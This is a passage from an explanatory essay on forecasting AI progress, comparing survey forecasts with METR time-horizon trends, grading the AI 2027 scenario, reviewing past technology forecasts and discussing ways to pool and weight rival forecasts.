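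The median answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) are close to an extension of METR's slowest trend. The table below compares them with a rough extrapolation from 1.5 hours on April 20. The extrapolation assumes that 80 percent horizons double as fast as the 50 percent horizons for which METR published doubling times.

| Forecast | Best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
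|---|---|
| Public (median) | 3 hours |
| Experts (median) | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters (median) | 3.5 hours |
| Trend since 2019 (doubling every 196 days) | 3.7 hours |
| Trend since 2023 (every 131 days) | 5.8 hours |
| Trend since 2024 (every 89 days) | 10.9 hours |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast and accounted for most of the growth experts expected for the year, with more than seven months left. One measurement of one model is noisy, and METR has revised its figures before. Still, the experts' median forecast will be right only if the record horizon barely grows in the remaining months.

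The panel's longer-range forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that a model would reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028, and the public by 2037. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, or nine months at METR's slowest rate. The experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply, doubted the measurements, or not extrapolated at all. If they deliberately forecast a slowdown, their forecast was causal, although it gave a later date than the trend did.

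Medians also hide much disagreement. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers another round of the survey, gives the example of LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming benchmark. The panel's median forecasts were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030. The institute plans to find out who was right on questions like this one and see what those people believe about other subjects.

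The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

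Multiplying the experts' 80 and 25 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Experts on the same panel gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, which is close to this report's definition of transformative AI. The two figures are compatible, because AI could transform society without meeting such a strict definition of AGI, and because a few very high answers can raise an average but not a median. Still, a date for "AGI" can be a poor substitute for a date for transformation.

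Superforecasters have become noticeably less conservative. On a ten-point scale of AI's importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. This is the change one would hope to see from people who had underestimated progress, but nobody can yet tell whether it made their forecasts more accurate. The same is true when forecasters on a panel or on Metaculus move their AGI dates earlier or later.

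### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario is a convenient test of causal forecasting because it contains many dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, graded the predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with the scenario. Their first overall estimate, in early 2026, was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised it to about 75 percent. The scenario therefore predicted faster progress than occurred, while the tournament's forecasters had predicted slower progress.

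The grade depends on some judgment calls. It combines the average results from each category, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was considered less central. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75 percent even in the first grading, and the median was 84 percent.

Some individual predictions were too high and others too low. In the scenario, AI models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted.

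The measured time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the originally published graph, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind the graph. The 1.04 figure is the better test of the model, but the 0.66 figure is the better test of what the group told readers in April 2025, because they saw the graph.

The scenario did badly on how much AI would speed up AI companies' software research. Much of the error came from its starting estimate. AI Futures Project says its figure for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. Someone replying on behalf of the graders at the blog Second Thoughts adds that the group mostly revised its view of the level of the speed-up, not of how fast it was growing. A low grade for "pace" can therefore result from a wrong estimate of the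 speed-up at the time of writing.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. These are harder to score, and some were safe. They concede that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now think the top American companies are within two months of each other.

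Self-graded results can still be correct, and the forecasters published a spreadsheet of every prediction and outcome. But they chose which quantities to count, how to combine them and which version of a forecast to grade. An outsider has graded a similar forecast, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard named after the essay, rates three of its major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The grader also wrote down in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to bias later grading.

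*AI 2027* used its 65 percent figure, with an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, to correct its forecast. This moved the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, originally forecast for 2027, to somewhere between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November, after METR's findings at Anthropic, the forecasters again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. If the November forecast is right, the slow progress in 2025 was a poor guide to 2027. This could easily happen, because the most distinctive claim in *AI 2027* is that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. Most of that acceleration comes after 2025, so the 2025 grades barely test the claim.

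### Good benchmark scores, bad revenue forecasts

AI Digest, a website about AI trends, also collected forecasts for 2025 from a larger group of 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media account. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts with the outcomes.

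| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; a human expert baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
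| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, much better than the tournament's participants had. But they had a big advantage, because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three and already knew how fast language models had improved since ChatGPT. Their worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Epoch AI thinks many of them judged by how hard the test seemed instead of extrapolating from its past scores, and that they expected companies to avoid reporting results that might look dangerous.

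The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' actual total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so extending the trend wasn't enough. An accurate forecast required a reason to expect growth to speed up.

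The survey also shows that a year of benchmark results can do little to settle disagreements about timelines. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people with different timelines may not disagree about the scores at all. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how much a high benchmark score indicates about ability outside the benchmark. RE-Bench, for instance, gives a model one well-defined problem at a time and quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once.

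Measures of impact don't consistently favor either side. Revenue grew faster than even these optimistic forecasters expected, while public concern about technology hardly changed. The forecasters also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

### Technology forecasts from the last century

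AI forecasts have a short record, so researchers have studied older predictions about technology. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast, such as its method, predicted its accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods and when they used quantitative methods.

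The share of predicted events that had happened by the time of the study was highest for experts. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. For transformative AI, this would suggest asking experts whether it is possible and using trends to estimate when it will arrive. But experts may have done better because they chose to predict events that were more likely to happen.

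Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the study, described the data in a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team reviewed 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess, and forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion. The team couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, which means that much of the variation in accuracy had other causes or was luck. The report and the 2013 article come from the same line of work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

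Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed this literature to find out how reliable forecasts of ten years or more are. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that it was hard to learn much of value. He also commissioned a follow-up study from Mullins on long-range forecasts, but found its results difficult to learn from too.

Many old forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that can only pass IQ tests. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is a fine record for someone who gave each prediction a 50 percent chance but a terrible one for someone who gave each 90 percent.

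Muehlhauser doubted the random baseline that Fye and Mullins used, because it is hard to define a random forecast of a new technology. He also noted that few studies can show why one forecast was more accurate than another. People use quantitative methods where they have numbers, and quantities with decades of measurements may be easier to predict by any method. A fair comparison would give the same questions to forecasters using different methods, as the Good Judgment Project did, but over decades instead of months.

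The older record is somewhat encouraging for forecasts about computers. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived by the end of the century, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communication did. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. Steady improvement in computer chips may be part of the reason. If so, the result applies better to forecasts of computing power than of what AI systems will be able to do with it.

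In their data, forecasters overestimated the wait for a predicted event as often as they underestimated it. This does not support the habit of moving every AI date later on the assumption that technology always takes longer than people think.

### Accurate forecasters still disagree about extinction

One purpose of the 2022 tournament was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of various long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. Therefore, neither the superforecasters' larger misses on AI benchmarks nor their records in earlier tournaments show whether their low estimates of extinction risk are right.

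Scoring forecasts of AI progress also can't settle how dangerous AI would be. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading pointed out that a prediction that a model is safely aligned can't be graded until something goes badly wrong.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but the results will be more informative if something surprising happens. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he has, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters only slightly, by 99 to 91.

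Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score. Suppose one person gives a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2030 and another gives practically zero. If humanity survives, someone who initially thought each was equally likely to be right should raise their confidence in the second person from 50 percent to only about 50.3 percent. Forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to score, because people will be alive to check them. For example, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the institute's panel thinks a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050.

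## Weighing the two kinds of forecast

In 2023 a forecaster had two careful estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2050. Cotra's model of the computing power such AI would need gave 47 percent, and Davidson's method, which starts from the record of failed attempts to build it, gave 11 percent. Neither approach had a track record good enough to rule out the other, and that is still true. Someone who takes both seriously needs a way to combine them, and every way to do that assumes something about where the two numbers came from.

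### Correcting a guess toward the average

Kahneman and Tversky's correction starts at the class average and moves a fraction r of the way to the forecaster's own estimate, where r reflects how well such estimates have predicted outcomes. For the textbook team, the class average was about 8.5 years, the middle of Fox's range, and the team's own estimate was two years. If r was 0.3, the corrected estimate is:

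8.5 + 0.3 × (2 − 8.5) = 6.55 years

The team needed eight years. The correction falls short because it deals with estimates that are too extreme, and the team's estimate was also too optimistic. To check for optimism, Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing the share of past cases that looked more promising than the present one with the share that turned out better than the estimate. The two shares should roughly match. Fox thought the team slightly below average, so about half of the other teams must have looked more promising, yet none that he could remember had finished in two years. An estimate that matched his impression would have been slightly over 8.5 years, and the correction would have left it almost unchanged for any value of r.

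Forecasters have to guess r for transformative AI, because nobody has the record needed to calculate it. Kahneman and Tversky suggest two ways to do this. A forecaster can place the quantity on a scale of predictability that runs from tomorrow's temperature down to stock prices, or estimate how often they would rank two cases correctly. If that share is p, then r is roughly 2p − 1. The second method works for a publisher, who can imagine ranking pairs of manuscripts, but transformative AI will arrive only once, so there are no pairs to rank. The forecaster therefore has to use the scale and guess whether transformative AI is closer in predictability to the temperature or to stock prices.

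The guess for r changes the result a good deal. Kahneman and Tversky designed the correction for quantities such as sales, but a forecaster can apply it by analogy to the probabilities for 2050, with Davidson's 11 percent as the class figure. The corrected probability is then 15 percent if r is 0.1, 22 percent if r is 0.3 and 40 percent if r is 0.8.

A forecaster who always moves toward the average will almost never predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky accept this objection, but reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many others. This is a good reply for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts. Transformative AI, however, is exceptional by definition, and failing to expect it could do far more harm than several false alarms. That potential harm is a reason to prepare for it even if its probability is low, but it doesn't make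 the probability any higher.

### Updating a base rate on evidence

A forecaster can also treat the base rate as a prior and update it with Bayes' rule. The rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if transformative AI arrives by 2050, divided by how probable it is otherwise. Suppose a forecaster starts at 11 percent, or odds of 0.124. An AI system then does something that the forecaster considers 60 percent likely by now if transformative AI is coming by 2050, and 20 percent likely if it isn't. The ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 0.37, a probability of 27 percent.

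Moving from 11 percent to 47 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7. This is a useful way to state the disagreement between the two models, since anyone who starts with Davidson's figure and ends near Cotra's should be able to name evidence that strong. Davidson's method suits this kind of updating because it has no input for what AI systems can do. The ratios are still judgments, because nobody has a sample of worlds in which transformative AI did and didn't arrive by the forecast date.

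Bayes' rule also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a record benchmark score has a likelihood ratio of 3, and so does a survey in which experts moved their dates for AGI closer. Multiplying the two gives 9, which raises a probability of 11 percent to 53 percent. But if the experts moved their dates because of that score, the survey adds almost no new evidence, and the probability should stay near 27 percent.

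A base rate can also already include some of the evidence a forecaster would use to adjust it. Kahneman and Tversky distinguish base-rate data from a Bayesian prior, which is what someone believed before receiving the latest information. Davidson's central estimate already accounts for rapid growth in research and computing power, so a forecaster who raises it because computing power is growing quickly counts that growth twice.

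The two models also overlap. Some versions of Davidson's calculation use the brain and evolution as benchmarks, as Cotra's does, and both draw on the same study of image-recognition algorithms. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

### How Epoch AI's staff weighted the models

Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how likely each of five models was to have essentially accurate assumptions and methods, then scaled each person's answers to add up to 1.

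| Model | Transformative AI or AGI by 2050 | Average weight | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| Davidson's record of past failure | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Growth modes, after Hanson | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Major insights still needed, at the past rate of discovery | 8% | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 |

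With the average weights, the combined forecast gave a 27 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050, with a median of 2089. By a rough calculation, individual staff members' weights would have given anywhere from 16 percent, for the person who trusted Cotra's model least, to 41 percent, for the person who trusted it most. Epoch AI says its staff differed mainly in how strongly they preferred inside-view or outside-view approaches, so the weights largely reflect the same disagreement they were supposed to help settle.

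Epoch AI also collected five forecasts that people had made by judgment, without an explicit model. These ranged from 40 to 63 percent for 2050 and combined to 57 percent, about twice the figure from the models. Epoch AI infers that the forecasters used information that none of the models contained, and thinks most forecasters were probably reasoning from recent progress in machine learning.

This comparison is now outdated. Cotra's dates already look too late, and averaging her model with four others that gave lower probabilities made the forecast even later. Averaging helps when some forecasts are too early and others too late, but a forecaster often can't tell beforehand whether that is the case.

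### Two ways to average

The simplest way to pool two probabilities is the arithmetic mean. For 11 and 47 percent, it gives 29 percent. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds:

pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

The odds here are 0.124 and 0.887, so the pooled odds are 0.33, or a probability of 25 percent. The difference between 25 and 29 percent hardly matters for most purposes.

The choice of averaging method makes a large difference for the two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together to argue about AI risk. Their final median forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. The arithmetic mean is 10 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 percent.

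The gap is so large because the arithmetic mean is barely affected by how small the lower number is. In the table, one forecast stays at 20 percent and the other varies.

| Other forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 in a million | 10.0% | 0.05% |

One worried forecaster can keep the arithmetic mean of two forecasts at 10 percent or more, however low the other forecast is. The geometric mean can fall almost to zero if one forecaster is absurdly confident that the event won't happen, and it is exactly zero if either forecast is zero.

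Epoch AI used both rules and explained why. It took the arithmetic mean of the models' probabilities because each model rests on different assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is right, the overall probability is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by the chance that each set is right. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two old cars, one with a 20 percent chance of breaking down and the other with a 0.12 percent chance. Only the arithmetic mean gives the correct chance of a breakdown, which is about 10 percent.

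Epoch AI combined the judgment-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, because the forecasters had already weighed everything they knew. On this reading, the forecasts are like imperfect measurements of the same quantity, rather than rival theories to choose among.

The two rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both 2050 forecasters see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The geometric mean gives 50 percent whether the forecasts are updated before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean gives 50 percent if they are updated first and 55 percent if they are pooled first. These results differ because the weights stayed fixed, whereas a forecaster averaging rival models should shift weight toward whichever model made the evidence more likely. Here that raises the weight on Cotra's model from 50 to 61 percent, and the answer is then 55 percent in either order. Keeping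 the weights fixed as evidence arrives is therefore a mistake for anyone who uses the arithmetic mean for Epoch AI's reason.

It isn't obvious which rule suits the forecasts of 20 and 0.12 percent. The two groups had spent eight weeks exchanging arguments, so they had much the same evidence, which favors the geometric mean. But they also disagreed about how the world works, such as whether killing everyone would still be hard for a very advanced AI. If one side is right about that, the situation is closer to the example of the two cars. There is also no special reason to weight the groups equally, since the organizers chose to recruit eleven people for each. With three times as much weight on the skeptics, the two rules give 5.1 and 0.45 percent.

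Both rules also assume that the forecasters don't have separate evidence to add together. If two people start at 1 percent and independently discover different facts, each of which justifies moving to 20 percent, someone who learned both facts should be at 86 percent. Any average of their two forecasts would still be 20 percent.

### Many rough models or one detailed one

Muehlhauser, who later reviewed the record of long-range forecasting, proposed taking several outside views, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything specific they had missed. In his example of choosing a restaurant, online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food each give a rough prediction, and together they favor a Thai place. He then changes his choice because he has eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, which the outside views didn't take into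 account.

For transformative AI by 2050, a forecaster following this advice might start with something like Epoch AI's 27 percent and adjust it for whatever the models leave out, such as AI's help with AI research, which Cotra's model omitted. The forecaster decides how large the adjustment should be.

Muehlhauser calls this "combining" models rather than "averaging" them because the usual statistical method of averaging assumes that exactly one of the models is right. According to research he cites, that method tends to select the single model closest to the truth, even when a blend of several would be closer. This is a concern for AI forecasts because each of Epoch AI's five models could easily be wrong.

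He also thought a forecaster should sometimes rely mostly on an inside view, when people understand the causes well and there are few similar cases. One of his examples is the speed of computer processors, which rose quickly for decades and then more slowly from around 2004. A researcher who looked into this for him found that engineers had long known how leaking current might end the trend. An industry roadmap from 2001 warned that known solutions could run out as early as 2003. But until 2007 the same series of roadmaps kept projecting speeds that turned out far too high, though these were officially targets, not predictions. The researcher found nobody who had said that the trend *would* stop. Engineers knew enough physics to work out what might stop the trend and roughly when, but not whether somebody would find a way around it. Forecasters who list possible obstacles to AI progress are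 in much the same position, but the theory they rely on is less settled.

Karnofsky's version of the argument is more about decisions. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which he wrote for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, contrasts two styles of reasoning. In sequence thinking, someone estimates every step in one model and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, they consider what each of several perspectives would recommend and limit the influence of the less reliable ones.

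His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research toward colonizing space. A sequence thinker estimates the value of space colonization, then marks it down by 95 percent for speculation, 75 percent for doubts about the organization, 80 percent because experts prefer vaccines, and another 95 percent for the poor record of such charities. Together these discounts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity still comes out ahead because the original estimate was so large. A cluster thinker chooses vaccines because most of the trustworthy considerations favor them.

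Karnofsky gives two main reasons for trusting the cluster. First, a single bad or missing estimate can make the conclusion of a long chain badly wrong. He mentions Hanson's ten-step argument for having one's body frozen after death, which gives each step a probability between 50 and 80 percent. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the conclusion no longer holds. Second, successful prediction systems usually combine several models without letting one dominate. He bases this partly on Tetlock's finding that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, forecast political events better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea.

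The point about missing links is weaker for AI risk than it looks, because a chain such as Carlsmith's can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Karnofsky himself thinks that sequence thinking is better for discussion and for finding surprising ideas, and that neither style is the ideal way to combine beliefs.

Cluster thinking doesn't combine 11 and 47 percent into a single probability, and Karnofsky says people often use it to reach a decision without settling what they believe. Both figures are high enough to justify funding some AI safety research, so that decision doesn't require choosing between them. They may support different decisions about whether to start a project that would bring benefits only after 2050, and the cluster thinker then gives more weight to whichever figure seems less likely to change with further study. Karnofsky's own published forecast, which drew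 on several models, was about a 50 percent chance by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

### Deferring to other people

Gregory Lewis, who also commented on Carlsmith's report, would have forecasters give their own models much less weight. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) describes two equally able people, Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed whether a tree is an oak and still disagree. Adam puts the probability at 80 percent and Beatrice at 40. An outsider who knew only that would say 60, and Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should too, because neither has reason to think the other is the one making the mistake.

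Adam may feel that this ignores the shape of the leaves, which he finds convincing. Lewis replies that Adam already took the leaves into account when he arrived at 80 percent. If Adam averages the two opinions and then moves back toward his own because of the leaves, he has counted that evidence twice.

The case for averaging forecasts gets stronger with more people, because independent errors tend to cancel. The average of ten equally good independent guesses typically has an error about a third as large as that of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has an error about a tenth as large. But AI forecasters aren't independent, because they read the same papers and often know one another. If the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasters cuts the typical error by only 26 percent, and averaging a hundred by 29 percent.

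Deference can make this worse. Suppose Adam thinks 80 percent, Beatrice moves from 40 to 60 after hearing from him, and a third person, Charlie, privately thinks 40. Charlie averages 80, 60 and 40 and gets 60, while the three original opinions average 53, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis therefore wants people to keep two numbers, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered", and usually to publish the first. Few people who publish AI timelines say which kind they are giving, so anyone who averages them can't tell how often the same few opinions are being counted.

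For 2050, Lewis advises setting aside both models and asking what informed people think. In Epoch AI's review, that gave 57 percent, higher than either model's figure. His advice helps much less with the 20 and 0.12 percent figures, because the dispute is partly about who the experts are. Lewis illustrates this problem with the early 1940s, when experts on explosives would have said that vastly more powerful explosives were not coming, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said they were. To pick the right group, someone would have had to know that the question was really about physics. The choice between specialists in AI risk and superforecasters with good general records is similar. Where experts disagree and nobody can tell which group is better placed, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer.

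Yudkowsky published a book against this kind of modesty in the same year. He argues that probability theory requires people to use everything they know, including what they know about themselves. Someone who has practiced correcting for known biases should estimate their accuracy from others who have done the same, rather than from everyone who thinks highly of their own reasoning. If people had to use only the broader group, he says, a superintelligent AI would have to conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient, since most people who have believed they were superhumanly intelligent were.

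He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of the world does. If they may overrule the majority there, they are already using their own judgment about when to defer. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at 10 percent. He reaches this figure by discounting ordinary believers, most of whom didn't form their views independently, and philosophers of religion, whose field may attract believers. These adjustments are sensible, but they rely on judgments about why people believe what they do, and Lewis concedes that weighting experts this way starts to look like an inside view.

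Yudkowsky does defer to particular people when he has seen evidence that their judgment is better than his. He once spent two months writing a scripted lesson against a colleague's advice, and it failed. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her after she has heard his reasons.

Yudkowsky and Lewis both allow for deference and judgment, but in practice they differ over how often a person should back their own view against informed opinion. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperform others. Lewis says the best contrarians he has looked at are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than not. Neither has counted such cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament supports Lewis to the extent that taking the median made forecasts more accurate, but the medians were far too low on AI benchmarks, which is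 the kind of failure Yudkowsky warns about.

In a 2017 review of Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, Bayesian Investor considers his complaints about misuse of the outside view legitimate but thinks he "goes a bit overboard". The reviewer also suspects that Yudkowsky's talk of reference class tennis shows too much confidence that he understands his opponents.

Yudkowsky rejects both base rates for AI and Cotra's anchors, so he wouldn't pool 11 and 47 percent. He would have a forecaster argue directly about the causes and accept that this may give only a vague answer about dates.

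### What Tetlock's findings add

Much of the advice to combine views and respect reference classes relies on Tetlock's research on political forecasting. Garfinkel, who doubts that economic growth accelerated over millennia, thinks the findings apply loosely to AI. He thinks they should make people more suspicious of their ability to reason through a long model without fooling themselves, and somewhat more willing to use a reference class, even one quite unlike those in Tetlock's studies.

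For example, some people used to argue that AI systems had recently reached the intelligence of insects, around when computers reached the computing power of an insect's brain. They inferred that human-level AI should arrive roughly when computers match a human brain, which might be soon. Garfinkel noticed that capable people had been making the same comparison for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the machines of around 1990 to insects, and Rodney Brooks built a research program in the 1990s on getting from insect-level to human-level intelligence. In 1998 Bostrom suggested that AI had reached insect level in the 1970s.

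This class of cases is useful even though it gives no date for AGI. If experts get the impression of insect-level intelligence from systems built decades apart, they would probably get it from the latest system whether or not that system is that intelligent. The likelihood ratio for the impression is then close to 1, so the impression should barely change a forecast. Here the base rate is used only to check one piece of evidence in a causal argument, not to produce the forecast itself.

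When someone questioned the comparison, Garfinkel accepted that Bostrom's remark may have been little more than a quip. He also agreed that the old cases would matter less once researchers defined insect-level intelligence properly and tested for it. He thought people had made the opposite mistake early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they reacted slowly because they gave too much weight to what they called an outside view.
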